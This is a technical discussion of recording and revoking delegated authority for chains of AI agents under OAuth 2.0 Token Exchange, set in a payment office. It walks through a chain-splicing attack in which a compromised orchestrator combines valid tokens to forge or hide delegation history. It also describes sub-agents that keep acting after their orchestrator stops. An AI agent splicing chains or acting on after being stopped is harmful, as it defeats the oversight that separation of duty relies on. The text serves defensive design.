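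## Recording the delegation chain in access tokens

Before the payment system can compare two chains, it has to find out who is in them. Its main evidence is the *access token* that arrives with each request, a credential that identifies the caller and its rights. Under OAuth 2.0, a widely used standard, a program gets this token from an *authorization server* without needing its user's password. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, 2020), a standard from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) also known as RFC 8693, extends OAuth to cover delegation. A token that follows RFC 8693 can list every agent in a chain, but the standard forbids services to base access decisions on most of that list.

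### How token exchange builds a chain

Many access tokens are signed lists of facts, or *claims*. These claims matter for delegation:

- `sub` identifies the *subject*, the person on whose behalf the request is made.
- `act` identifies the *current actor*, the party now acting for the subject.
- A second `act` inside the first identifies an earlier actor, and so on inwards.
- `may_act` identifies a party that is allowed to become the actor.

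The subject is normally the source of the right, and the current actor is the performer.

To act for Alice, an agent sends the authorization server a *subject token*, which identifies Alice, and an *actor token*, which identifies the agent. The server validates both and decides whether to issue a new token that contains both names. If the agent sends only Alice's token, it can get at most an impersonation token, which has Alice as its subject and no actor. Because impersonation hides the agent, the office should have its server reject agents' requests that lack an actor token.

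Suppose Alice asks an orchestrator to prepare payment 417, and the orchestrator gives the job to Sub-agent 1. This takes two exchanges:

1. Alice's token has a `may_act` claim that names the orchestrator. The orchestrator sends this token to the server with its own actor token. The server confirms that the names match and issues a token for calling Sub-agent 1.
2. Sub-agent 1 receives that token with its instructions. It sends the token to the server with its own actor token, and gets one that the payment system will accept.

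| Token | Intended recipient | Subject | Current actor | Earlier actor | Permissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice's original token | Authorization server | Alice | None | None | Read invoices, prepare and approve payments |
| After the orchestrator's exchange | Sub-agent 1 | Alice | Orchestrator | None | Prepare payments |
| After Sub-agent 1's exchange | Payment system | Alice | Sub-agent 1 | Orchestrator | Prepare payments |

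Without its issuer and expiry time, the last token looks like this:

```
{
  "aud": "payment-system",
  "sub": "alice",
  "scope": "payments:prepare",
  "act": {
    "sub": "sub-agent-1",
    "act": { "sub": "orchestrator" }
  }
}
```

The `aud` (audience) claim identifies the intended recipient, and `scope` lists the permissions. The oldest actor is the most deeply nested, so the chain is Alice, orchestrator, Sub-agent 1. In this example, the permissions shrink because the orchestrator asked for fewer. The standard suggests limiting scope to prevent abuse but leaves the decision to the server.

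The token's subject is not always the original holder of the right. If Arthur delegates the Approver role to Nadia and she starts an agent, the subject will probably be Nadia, because she logged in. Arthur appears only in the office's list of role delegations. A payment system that relied on the token alone would check whether Nadia was the preparer, but not whether Arthur was.

### Which comparisons the standard allows

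Under the IETF standard, a service that receives a token must consider only its top-level claims and the current actor when deciding whether to grant access. Earlier actors are "informational only and are not to be considered in access control decisions".

The effect is clearest in the earlier case where Alice's and Bob's chains run through the same orchestrator:

| What the payment system compares | Preparing | Approving | Result | Does the standard allow it? |
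|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both subjects | Alice | Bob | Different | Yes |
| Both current actors | Sub-agent 1 | Sub-agent 2 | Different | Yes |
| First subject, second current actor | Alice | Sub-agent 2 | Different | Yes |
| First current actor, second subject | Sub-agent 1 | Bob | Different | Yes |
| Both earlier actors | Orchestrator | Orchestrator | Same | No |

A Type-2 constraint requires only the four permitted comparisons, so a service can enforce it in full without breaking the standard. The service can't enforce the full-chain comparison, which would find the shared orchestrator. Longer chains have more possible pairs, 25 when each chain has five parties, but the service may still compare only four. The rule also prevents the service from refusing a request because the chain is too long or includes an agent that the office distrusts.

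The office may still log earlier actors and search the logs for shared orchestrators, but the payment may have gone through by then. The authorization server handles every exchange, so it could keep its own record of each chain for the payment system to check before paying. The rule as written covers only the earlier actors nested in a token, so it does not apply to a separate record.

The office could also put the chain in a separate top-level claim, since the rule lets services consider those. *Delegation Chain for OAuth 2.0* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes one called `delegation_chain`. It would also record the limits on each agent's authority, whereas `act` shows only who acted. Any such claim works only between services that agree on what it means.

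### Chain splicing

The standard's caution about earlier actors looks sensible given an attack that Chiradeep Chhaya (2026) described to the IETF's OAuth working group in February 2026. His paper, *Delegation Chain Splicing in OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange (RFC 8693)*, explains how two valid tokens can produce a record of a delegation chain that never happened.

Suppose Alice and Bob now use separate orchestrators. The genuine chains are Alice, her orchestrator, Sub-agent 1 and Bob, his orchestrator, Sub-agent 2. An attacker could combine them as follows:

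1. The attacker takes over Alice's orchestrator, which holds a valid token with Alice as subject and itself as current actor.
2. The orchestrator gets a valid credential for Sub-agent 2. It might find one in a shared log, or Sub-agent 2 might be under the attacker's control too and hand one over.
3. The orchestrator asks for an exchange, with Alice's token as the subject token and Sub-agent 2's credential as the actor token.
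4. The server finds that both signatures are genuine. It issues a token for the chain Alice, Alice's orchestrator, Sub-agent 2.

Neither Alice nor her orchestrator had authority to bring in Sub-agent 2, which was supposed to work only for Bob. But the standard doesn't require the server to check that the two tokens belong to the same piece of work.

In the payment office, the false chain could make Sub-agent 2 look like the preparer of a payment, so that the system refuses a legitimate approval. The same method could also hide the orchestrator. If the orchestrator had kept Alice's original token, which lists no actor, it could pair that token with another agent's credential to get a new token that lists Alice and that agent but not the orchestrator. An orchestrator that controlled both the preparation and the approval of a payment could remove itself from one of the two chains, and even a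 full-chain comparison would pass.

Chhaya rates the weakness as critical for systems that rely on the chain for access decisions or audits. That seems too high as a general rating, because the attacker must already control one agent and have another's credential, and the paper's analysis is based on the standard's text and hypothetical cases, without a test on a running server. Still, an office that uses the chain to enforce separation of duty is the kind of system Chhaya means.

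Chhaya expected three objections. The most obvious is that earlier actors are informational only, so a false history does no harm. He answers that auditors will use whatever is in the logs, and that blaming the wrong agent is itself a security failure. A more direct answer is that the splice changes the current actor, which services are allowed to act on. In one of his examples, an oncologist's note-taking agent appears to have delegated to an agent that writes radiology reports. A records system that looked only at the doctor and the current actor could still give the radiology agent access to cancer patients' files.

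This attack works even though the authorization server is honest, because one dishonest agent gives it inputs that don't belong together. Defenders of the standard might also argue that everyone has to trust the server anyway, but that trust doesn't prevent the attack. When a chain crosses several companies, no single server handles the whole chain.

The last objection is that unsigned steps let a server remove names for privacy. Chhaya would replace each removed name with a signed note of its removal, because otherwise nobody can tell a legitimate deletion from a splice.

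His proposed repairs differ in what they would catch:

| Repair | What it would stop | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| The server enforces `may_act` | An actor that the subject token doesn't authorise | An authorised actor that the attacker controls |
| The subject token's audience must match the actor token's subject | A credential from anyone but the intended recipient | An orchestrator that first asks for a token addressed to Sub-agent 2 |
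| The server signs a receipt for each step | A later server that invents earlier steps | A false step that an honest server has already accepted |
| Services check the chain against a central record of delegations | A chain with no matching record | A false delegation that is in the record |
| The server limits the length of chains | Unusually long chains | A spliced chain of normal length |

The server would stop the splice in the example if it both enforced `may_act` and matched the audience. The token that names Alice's orchestrator as the current actor was issued for calling Sub-agent 1, so the server would reject Sub-agent 2's credential.

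### Replies from the working group

Ayesha Dissanayaka, who is working on a related draft about AI agents that act for users, agreed that the standard had a gap. But she thought it impractical to list every permitted actor at the start, because the sub-agents an orchestrator will need often aren't known in advance. Her group was considering requiring the orchestrator to request the server's permission each time it brings in another agent. The server could approve trusted agents itself and ask the user about risky ones. She also suggested the audience match.

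Chhaya supported both ideas and recommended enforcing `may_act` as well. He pointed out several difficulties:

- An orchestrator can ask for a token addressed to an agent that it has no right to involve. The audience match then passes, so the server must check the new delegation before it issues the token.
- A token may be addressed to "agent-x-service" while the copy that answers identifies itself as "agent-x-instance-47". The server needs to know that they are the same agent.
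- A token with several intended recipients weakens the match, and a token with none removes it.
- Every delegation requires a call to the server, which slows long chains and stops all delegation if the server is down.

Jeff Lombardo, a security specialist at Amazon Web Services, argued in a message of March 12, 2026 that whether to allow an exchange is a risk decision for each server, and that no single rule could suit every case. He supported more security guidance but not more mandatory requirements. He agreed that the IETF should standardise a chain of actors, but in a separate document, partly because the chain reveals past interactions.

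Lombardo also rejected Chhaya's comparison with a 2025 Microsoft Entra ID flaw, which came from unsigned tokens and a missing check on which organisation they belonged to. Chhaya conceded that the connection was weaker than he had claimed, and now mainly wanted the documentation to name the attacks. As far as he knew, no mainstream authorization server checked the integrity of delegation chains, and he thought most developers would never consider the problem unless someone pointed it out.

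Lombardo is probably right that a general standard can't settle every case, but the payment office can configure its own server to require a `may_act` claim and a single intended recipient for any token that leads to a payment. This would make the recorded chain more reliable, but it wouldn't stop one orchestrator from handling both steps for Alice and Bob, because those chains are genuine.

### A draft that lets services use the whole chain

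*Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) proposes an exception to the rule against using earlier actors in access decisions. If a token contains a claim that selects one of the proposed profiles, the actors it discloses can be used as evidence in those decisions. The rule still applies to tokens without that claim.

Each workflow gets an identifier, `acti`, that stays the same through every exchange. An agent joins the chain only when it acts towards another party, so merely receiving a token doesn't add it. The six profiles combine two kinds of evidence with three levels of disclosure:

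| Disclosure | Declared profile | Verified profile | What a service can compare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | declared-full | verified-full | The subject and every actor |
| Subset | declared-subset | verified-subset | The subject and any actors that the server chooses to reveal |
| Actor-only | declared-actor-only | verified-actor-only | The subject and the current actor |

In a *declared* profile, the service relies on the authorization server's account of the chain. This assumes that no agent colludes with its own server. In a *verified* profile, each agent also signs a proof of its step, and the token carries a cryptographic summary that links the steps. An attacker would then need Sub-agent 2's signing key as well as its credential to splice it into Alice's chain.

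For separation of duty, the level of disclosure matters more than the kind of evidence. Only the two full profiles guarantee that the shared orchestrator is visible to the payment system. A verified-actor-only token has stronger evidence than a declared-full token, but it hides the orchestrator, and the draft forbids services from guessing at hidden actors. The draft's example of actor-only disclosure is a bank's wire-payment pipeline. A bank that adopted that profile would have to look for shared orchestrators in the authorization server's records.

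The agent that starts a workflow requests the profile, and nobody can change it until the workflow ends. A compromised orchestrator would request the profile that reveals least, so the payment system should reject any token for preparing or approving a payment unless the token uses a full profile.

The subject can also be unreliable, because the draft allows a server to replace Alice's usual identifier with an alias that lasts for one workflow. If Alice starts two workflows, she could appear under two names, and a check that compares subjects would wrongly pass. The original standard also permits pseudonyms for privacy. An office that compares subjects must therefore require one lasting identifier per person, at least in the tokens its payment system receives.

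### What happens when a chain branches

Prasad and colleagues leave out *sibling discovery*, meaning a standard way to find the other branches of a workflow. Suppose Alice tells one orchestrator to get payment 417 both prepared and approved, and it assigns the two steps to different sub-agents. Under full disclosure, the tokens contain these actors:

- preparing: orchestrator, Sub-agent 1
- approving: orchestrator, Sub-agent 2

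Sub-agent 2's token doesn't mention Sub-agent 1, because Sub-agent 1 is not on the delegation path to Sub-agent 2. The payment system can still connect the two branches if it stored the first token's details with the payment. Both tokens have the same workflow identifier and, within one organisation, the same subject, so even a Type-1 constraint would block the approval.

The omission matters more when different systems handle the two steps. If a purchasing system records the preparation and the bank's system receives the approval, the bank gets a valid chain that doesn't include the preparation branch. The draft provides no standard request the bank could use to find out what else happened in that workflow, so the purchasing system has to send the preparation chain along with the payment.

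The workflow identifier doesn't help if Alice and Bob start separate workflows with the same orchestrator, because each workflow has its own identifier. In that case, the payment system has to compare the earlier actors in both chains.

### The actor profile and actor receipts

Another draft, *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026), proposes a common format for actors in three kinds of token, because current systems represent them inconsistently. Some systems identify the actor only by the software registration that requested the token. This does not distinguish between agents that share a registration, as they might if the office buys them from a single supplier.

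The profile would add a label, `sub_profile`, that classifies a party as a user, a service account, an AI agent or another kind of software. The payment office could use it to require that the subject of every approval be a person, or to reject an AI agent as the current actor on large payments. However, access decisions under the profile depend on the subject and the current actor, so it doesn't help the payment system find a shared orchestrator.

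A companion draft, McGuinness's *OAuth Actor Receipts for Delegation Provenance* (2026), deals with trust between authorization servers. When a chain crosses several companies, a service normally has to trust the last server's account of everything that happened before. Receipts would let it check each step separately:

1. A server that adds an actor to the chain signs a receipt for that step.
2. The new receipt includes a hash, or digital fingerprint, of the previous one.
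3. The token carries all the receipts, with the newest first.
4. The service checks each signature against the keys of the server that made it, and checks that the receipts match the actors listed in the token.

Signed receipts prevent a dishonest server near the end of the chain from inventing the earlier steps. But a server that accepts a splice as genuine would sign a receipt for the false step. McGuinness also warns of splicing across companies, where an attacker who takes over one server could create receipts for a different person and attach them to Alice's chain. If the companies use different identifiers for Alice, the mismatch might go unnoticed. McGuinness suggests rejecting chains in which the subject's identifier changes, or using a trusted list that links the identifiers.

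Receipts may cover only part of a chain, leaving the oldest steps without them. In the payment example, the missing receipt would be the orchestrator's, which the office needs most. The office should require outside suppliers to provide receipts for every step. Receipts add little inside a company with a single authorization server, because that server's signature on the token already covers the whole chain.

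Prasad and colleagues keep the detailed evidence at the authorization server and put a summary in the token. Receipts put the full evidence in the token, which makes the token longer but lets a service verify the evidence without requesting records from each server. The receipts draft has no workflow identifier, so a checker would have to match the identifiers of individual tokens and receipts. It also treats receipts as history, not authority, so a valid set of receipts is never enough to approve a request. Another companion draft, in the IETF archive, would also have each agent sign its own step.

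None of these proposals is a standard. They are Internet-Drafts, which lapse after six months unless their authors update them:

| Document | Date | Stated expiry | What it offers a checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token exchange | January 2020 | None (a Proposed Standard) | The subject and the current actor |
| Actor profile | April 30, 2026 | November 1, 2026 | Labels that separate people from agents |
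| Delegation chain | June 6, 2026 | December 8, 2026 | The limits applied at each step |
| Actor chains | June 15, 2026 | December 17, 2026 | Earlier actors, under full disclosure |
| Actor receipts | July 2026 | January 5, 2027 | A signature from each server |

By December 5, 2026, the actor profile had expired, and neither it nor the actor-chain draft appeared to have a newer version. Prasad and colleagues had moved their proposal from one IETF working group to another since April. An office building a payment system now should keep its own record in a format that doesn't depend on any of the drafts.

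### The minimum record for each step

The payment system should write this record itself whenever somebody prepares, changes or approves a payment. For the shared orchestrator, the two records might look like this:

| What to record | Preparation | Approval |
|---|---|---|
| Payment and step | 417, prepare | 417, approve |
| Details at that moment | Supplier 12, $480, account ending 6021 | Supplier 12, $480, account ending 6021 |
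| Right used and its original holder | Prepare payments, Alice | Approve payments, Bob |
| Every party in order | Alice, orchestrator, Sub-agent 1 | Bob, orchestrator, Sub-agent 2 |
| Owner of each agent | Omar | Omar |
| Who confirmed the chain, and whether it is complete | The office's authorization server, complete | The office's authorization server, complete |
| Token identifier and time | T-8821, 9:04 | T-8856, 9:31 |

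The system can use the payment details to detect a change made after approval. Any correction needs its own record because it counts as part of the preparation.

A separate entry records the original holder when the token's subject holds the right only by delegation, as Nadia does. The system takes the original holder's name, in this case Arthur's, from the office's list of role delegations and puts it at the start of the chain.

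Agents should appear under their registered identities. Each name should include the organisation that issued it, since two suppliers may both have an agent called "agent-7". The token identifier and time let an investigator find the matching entries in the authorization server's log, though they aren't needed for the comparison.

The entry on completeness prevents the common mistake of treating a partial chain as complete. A chain that lists only Alice and Sub-agent 1 could mean that Alice instructed the sub-agent directly, or that a server left out the orchestrator. If the system can't determine which, it can't rule out a conflict, so it should hold the payment until someone in neither chain reviews it.

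## Revoking delegated authority down the chain

An office that records a delegation chain also needs a way to end it. When Arthur recovers, somebody has to take the Approver role back from Nadia, who has delegated it to Tom. The office must decide who may revoke the role, whether Tom loses it too, and what happens if Nadia can still approve payments by another route.

### RDM2000's eight types of revocation

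Zhang and colleagues treat these as three separate choices.

*Grant-dependency* determines who may revoke a delegation. In a grant-dependent revocation, only the delegator can. This is RDM2000's default, so anyone who can delegate a role can also take it back. Grant-independent revocation lets other people revoke too, but the paper defines who they are in two ways. Its description allows any original member of the delegating role, while its formal rule requires someone earlier in the delegatee's chain. If Arthur is in hospital and Nadia starts misusing his role, another original Approver could stop her under the description but not under the formal rule, because Arthur is the only person before her in the chain. The office should adopt the wider version for approval rights.

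*Propagation* determines whether the revocation reaches further delegations. A cascading revocation removes them and a non-cascading one leaves them in place.

*Dominance* concerns roles that the delegatee inherits. Suppose Nadia has been delegated both the Approver role and the more senior Finance Manager role. A weak revocation removes only the Approver role, so she can still approve payments as Finance Manager. A strong revocation also removes the delegated senior role, but it may have no effect if the person revoking isn't allowed to remove that role. It also wouldn't remove any permission that Nadia received through one of PBDM's temporary roles. After any revocation, the office should test whether she can still approve a payment.

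Two settings for each choice give eight types. Here they are for the police department, where John revokes the role of Project 1 lead from Cathy:

| Effect | Only the delegator may revoke | Others may revoke too |
|---|---|---|
| Cathy loses the lead role | Weak non-cascading (WNDR) | WNIR |
| She also loses any senior role she received by delegation | Strong non-cascading (SNDR) | SNIR |
| Cathy loses the lead role, and everyone below her in the chain loses theirs | Weak cascading (WCDR) | WCIR |
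| All of the above | Strong cascading (SCDR) | SCIR |

### What happens to Mark and Lewis

If John uses a weak revocation, the result for the officers in his delegation tree depends on whether it cascades:

| Officer | Before | After a cascading revocation | After a non-cascading revocation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cathy | Lead, from John | Removed | Removed |
| Mark | Collaborator, from Cathy | Removed | Collaborator, from John |
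| Lewis | Collaborator, from Cathy | Removed | Collaborator, from John |
| David | Collaborator, from John | Unchanged | Unchanged |

The non-cascading version takes two steps. Removing Cathy leaves a hole in the delegation tree, because the entries for Mark and Lewis still name her as their delegator. She is no longer a lead, so she can't revoke their roles, and under the default rule nobody else can either. Zhang and colleagues therefore suggest that John take over her delegations. The system replaces each entry

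((Cathy, lead), (u, r)) with ((John, director), (u, r))

where u is Mark or Lewis and r is the collaborator role.

This closes the hole, but it also moves Mark and Lewis from depth 2 to depth 1. If the maximum depth is 2, they might now be able to delegate when they couldn't before. John also becomes responsible for two people he didn't choose.

The rewritten entries are a more serious problem for separation of duty. Suppose Nadia prepares payment 417 and delegates the Approver role to Tom. Arthur then revokes her role without cascading and takes over her delegation. When Tom approves the payment, his chain runs from Arthur to Tom, so even comparing full chains reveals no conflict, although Nadia chose the person who approved her payment.

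The non-cascading revocation that Bertino, Samarati and Jajodia describe in *An Extended Authorization Model for Relational Databases* (1997) also reissues onward grants in the revoker's name. They noticed the accountability problem this creates, and suggest telling the revoker about the reissued grants or keeping a log of who originally made them. The payment office needs the log, and its separation-of-duty check should use the names in it.

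Whether revocation should cascade depends on why the delegation is ending. Cramer and Casini, in *Postulates for Revocation Schemes*, would keep an employee's onward delegations when the employee changes jobs, but remove them if the employee has abused the right. For payment approvals, cascading seems the better default in both cases. Arthur can delegate to Tom again if he wants him to continue, and the system will then test Tom against the current rules. Cascading also causes little disruption for most sub-agents, since an orchestrator can start new ones.

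### Stopping someone from getting the right back

Hagström and colleagues classified revocations in 2001 along three dimensions that only partly match RDM2000's. Cramer and Casini describe and criticise their scheme.

| Question | RDM2000 | Hagström and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Who may revoke? | Grant-dependency | Not a separate dimension |
| Does it reach onward delegations? | Propagation | Propagation |
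| Does it remove rights gained by other routes? | Dominance, for roles senior to the revoked one | Dominance, for grants from other people |
| Can somebody restore the right? | Not covered | Resilience |

*Resilience* depends on whether the system deletes a permission or adds a negative one. After a deletion, another person can grant the same permission again. A negative permission is a ban that overrides existing and later grants until somebody lifts it. If an attacker takes over an agent, deleting its right to approve payments isn't enough, because an Approver who doesn't know about the takeover might delegate the right again.

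A negative permission can also suspend a right temporarily. In the model of Bertino and colleagues, it blocks a person's positive permissions without deleting them, so they work again once the negative permission ends. It does not affect grants the person has made to others. If the office suspends an orchestrator's rights this way, its sub-agents keep theirs, and the orchestrator can no longer revoke them. The office would have to issue a negative permission for each sub-agent as well.

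Cramer and Casini found several faults in the 2001 definitions. A revocation can be both weak and resilient, but the two properties conflict, since a weak revocation should leave other people's grants alone and a resilient one overrides them. The order of events can also matter when it shouldn't. Suppose Arthur has delegated separately to Nadia and Tom, and makes a strong, cascading deletion of Nadia's right just as she is about to delegate to Tom too. Tom keeps the right he got from Arthur if Arthur acts first, but loses the rights he got from both of them if Nadia does. Agents can delegate within fractions of a second of each other, so an office that used these definitions might not be able to predict who would keep access.

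### Removing rights at once or checking them later

Cascading revocation in RDM2000 can be *eager* or *lazy*. The eager approach follows every path below Cathy and removes Mark and Lewis immediately. The lazy approach removes only Cathy. When Mark next activates his role, the system checks every membership in his path, finds that Cathy's is no longer valid, and refuses the activation.

Zhang and colleagues consider eager revocation hard to implement in a distributed system because of the computation it needs. They argue that the delay in lazy revocation doesn't create an opening for attack, since the system checks Mark's path before he can use the role. That is true only if he has to activate the role again, because a check at activation doesn't stop him from using a role that is already active.

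Databases have a similar gap. *An Authorization Mechanism for a Relational Database System* (Griffiths and Wade, 1976) describes a design for System R, an IBM research database, that checks a user's right to a table once per transaction. The user keeps that right until the transaction ends, even if somebody revokes it first. Transactions are usually short, but an agent's session may last all day, so a lazy system should check an agent's path at every sensitive action.

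Lazy revocation can also restore old delegations. Suppose John makes Cathy a lead again before Mark tries to use his role. If the system checks only whether Cathy is currently a lead, it will treat Mark's old path as valid. Giving each delegation its own identifier prevents this, because Cathy's new delegation has a different identifier from the one in Mark's path.

Lazy revocation suits short-lived sub-agents because many will have finished before an eager search reaches them, and an orchestrator may start new ones while the search is running. Both approaches are difficult when services are spread across several companies, because eager revocation has to reach every service and lazy revocation needs every service to have the current status of each link in the chain. Credentials that expire quickly limit how long a service can act on an outdated status.

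The payment office could use both. It can remove people from its own role list eagerly, so that auditors see the true membership, and have the payment system check the whole path before each payment.

### When a delegatee has two delegators

RDM2000 rules out most cases of this kind, but other systems allow them. Suppose Grace is a second Approver at the payment office:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
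| 9:00 | Arthur delegates the Approver role to Nadia |
| 9:10 | Nadia delegates it to Tom |
| 9:20 | Grace also delegates it to Nadia |
| 9:30 | Arthur revokes his delegation, with cascading |

Nadia should keep the role because Grace independently gave it to her. Griffiths and Wade define revocation as leaving the system as if the revoked grant had never happened. Without Arthur's delegation, Nadia would not have had the role to give Tom at 9:10, so Tom loses it. Their algorithm removes any onward grant made before the earliest grant the delegatee still has.

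Comparing the times also stops two people from keeping their access by delegating the role to each other. If Tom had delegated the role back to Nadia at 9:15, she would seem to have a source other than Arthur. But a grant she received at 9:15 can't support the one she made at 9:10, so the algorithm removes both grants.

In the original design, if Nadia delegates to Tom again at 9:25, the database ignores the new grant as a duplicate and keeps only the earlier time. Tom then loses the role at 9:30, even though Grace's delegation would have supported the second grant. Storing both grants fixes this flaw.

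Arthur might also have given Nadia the role specifically so that she could pass it to Tom for one job. He would then expect Tom to lose the role when he revokes Nadia's grant, whatever Grace has done. Griffiths and Wade therefore let users put a *label* on a grant. Revoking a labelled grant also removes the onward grants with the same label, unless the delegatee has that labelled grant from another source. For an agent, the label could be a task identifier.

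### Revoking one link between agents

Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, apply a simpler rule to agents: an agent keeps its authority as long as at least one valid path connects it to a trusted starting point. For a graph of delegations G and a revoked link e, the agents that lose authority are

T(e, G) = reach(G) \ reach(G \ {e})

Here reach(G) is the set of agents reachable from a trusted starting point by following delegations. The formula gives the agents who had authority before the revocation but not after it. The rule ignores the order of the delegations, so Tom would keep the Approver role through Grace and Nadia.

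Suppose Alice's and Bob's orchestrators both delegate the right to read invoices to a shared checking agent, which passes it to a helper at an outside supplier:

| What is revoked | Removing everyone below the link | Removing only agents inside the office | VERA's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice's link to the checking agent | Checking agent and helper lose access | Checking agent loses access | Both keep access through Bob |
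| Both links to the checking agent | Both lose access | Checking agent loses access, but the helper keeps it | Both lose access |

Removing everyone below the link interrupts Bob's legitimate work. If both links are revoked, removing only the office's own agents is a security failure, because the helper keeps its access without a valid source.

Systems that calculate each revocation separately also get the second row wrong. Removing either Alice's or Bob's link alone affects nobody, because the other link remains, so a system that adds up the two results revokes nothing. In 39,991 simulated sets of two to four revocations, calculating them separately missed at least one agent about 21% of the time. An office that closes a project or responds to an attack should therefore calculate all the revocations together.

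Liu and colleagues also ran agent workflows built with LangGraph, a popular software framework. VERA preserved the agent's access in all 320 revocations where the agent had another delegator, while removing everyone below the revoked link never did. The researchers designed these workflows, so the result is little evidence of how often agents have more than one delegator in practice. Some probably do, since 31 of 47 workflow graphs from public LangGraph applications contained an agent or step with more than one predecessor.

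VERA uses signed delegations and signed lists of the links each agent has accepted, so that services can check a revocation without contacting a central authority. VERA does not deliver revocations, so a service that hasn't received Alice's revocation will continue to honour her delegation.

The rule that one path is enough doesn't suit every case. Whether access should survive depends partly on why somebody is revoking it:

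| Situation | Should access through the other delegator survive? |
|---|---|
| Arthur has returned to work | Yes, if Grace still wants Nadia to cover for her |
| The task for which Arthur delegated has finished | Yes for Grace's work, but no for delegations made for Arthur's task |
| Arthur and Grace both had to agree | No, because one agreement is now missing |
| An attacker controls the delegatee | No, so the office should revoke the agent itself and not just one link |

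Even when a person's access survives a revocation, its source can change. Suppose Grace prepared payment 417. At 9:29 Tom could approve it with Arthur's right, because Grace was not in that chain. At 9:31, under VERA's rule, his only chain starts with Grace, so the payment system must refuse his approval.

### Sub-agents that outlive their orchestrator

Sub-agents can carry on after their orchestrator stops, because they may be running on other machines with credentials that services still accept. Deochake (2026), in *Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials*, calls them "zombie agents" and proposes tying their credentials to signs of life from the parent:

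1. The parent agent signs a short message, called a *heartbeat*, at regular intervals.
2. A sub-agent attaches a recent heartbeat to every request, along with its own signature.
3. The service checks both signatures and rejects the request if the heartbeat is too old.

The service needs only the parent's public key and a clock. When the parent stops, the heartbeats stop, and the sub-agent soon has none that a service will accept. The longest it can keep working is

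maximum age of a heartbeat + interval between heartbeats + difference between the clocks

With a maximum age of 30 seconds and an interval of 10, that is 40 seconds if the clocks agree. Suppose Paula stops her orchestrator at 9:10:00 while a sub-agent is preparing payments:

| Sub-agent's credential | Last issued | Stops working | Time after Paula's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-hour access token | 9:00:00 | 10:00:00 | 50 minutes |
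| Five-minute certificate | 9:08:00 | 9:13:00 | 3 minutes |
| Heartbeat | 9:10:00 | By 9:10:40 | Up to 40 seconds |

The first two rows apply when the service doesn't check with the issuer that the credential is still valid. Within one office, the payment system can check before every payment and hold it if the issuer doesn't respond. Heartbeats are more useful when the service may be cut off from the issuer.

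Deochake tested five agents that kept making tool calls after their orchestrator stopped. With one-hour tokens, they made 175 more calls in the 45 seconds before the test ended. With heartbeats set to cut them off within 20 seconds, they made 48 calls in about 12 seconds and then none. That is a large improvement, but a heartbeat alone is not enough for irreversible steps such as payments, since 48 calls could include many of them. The agents used GPT-4o-mini, an old model, and a faster one could make more calls in the same time.

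Relying on heartbeats also makes the service less reliable, because it rejects legitimate agents when heartbeats get lost, although in a simulation with 10% of messages lost this happened to only 0.15% of requests. Each credential depends on one parent, so an agent that works for both Alice's and Bob's orchestrators would need two credentials, which would at least show whose authority it was using.

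Revocation can't recall a request that an agent has sent. Zhou and Zhang point out that some services can cancel a pending request or report whether it went through, while others can't. Suppose a sub-agent sends a $4,000 payment to the bank and loses its rights before the bank replies. If the office immediately returns the $4,000 to the shared budget, another agent could spend it again. If the office never returns it, useful work may stop. The office should keep the money reserved until it learns whether the payment went through.

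### Keeping records of completed steps

Revocation should remove the right to act in future but keep the evidence of what somebody did with that right. Griffiths and Wade use a definition under which a revoked grant might as well never have existed, which makes sense for a list of current permissions but not for a payment's history. Cramer and Casini quote a similar principle from the 2001 classification, that after a deletion "no trace remains" of the grant.

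In the Treasurer sequence, Alice transfers her role to Bob, who prepares a cheque, and she revokes the transfer so that she can approve it herself. Whether the system stops her depends on what it stored when Bob acted:

| What the system stored with the cheque | What remains after the revocation | Result when Alice tries to approve |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's name | Bob | Allowed |
| Bob's name and a link to the delegation | Bob and a link to a deleted entry | The system can't identify the source |
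| A copy of the whole chain | Alice, Bob | Refused |

The middle version is easy to build by accident, because a link takes less space than a copy and works until somebody revokes the delegation. The payment system should store a copy and never change it when a delegation ends or passes to another delegator.

The same applies to retired agents. An orchestrator may delete a sub-agent minutes after the sub-agent prepares a payment, but Bob might not approve that payment until the following week. The sub-agent's identifier and owner must stay in the record, and the office should never give the identifier to another agent, because a later check could then confuse the two.

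The office needs to keep these records at least until nobody can act on the payment again, including to correct or refund it. The records also help when the office revokes a delegation because of an attack. If the office learns on Friday that an attacker has controlled an agent since Tuesday, it can find every payment since then that had the agent in its chain. A person may need to review the agent's approvals even if they were valid when the agent made them.
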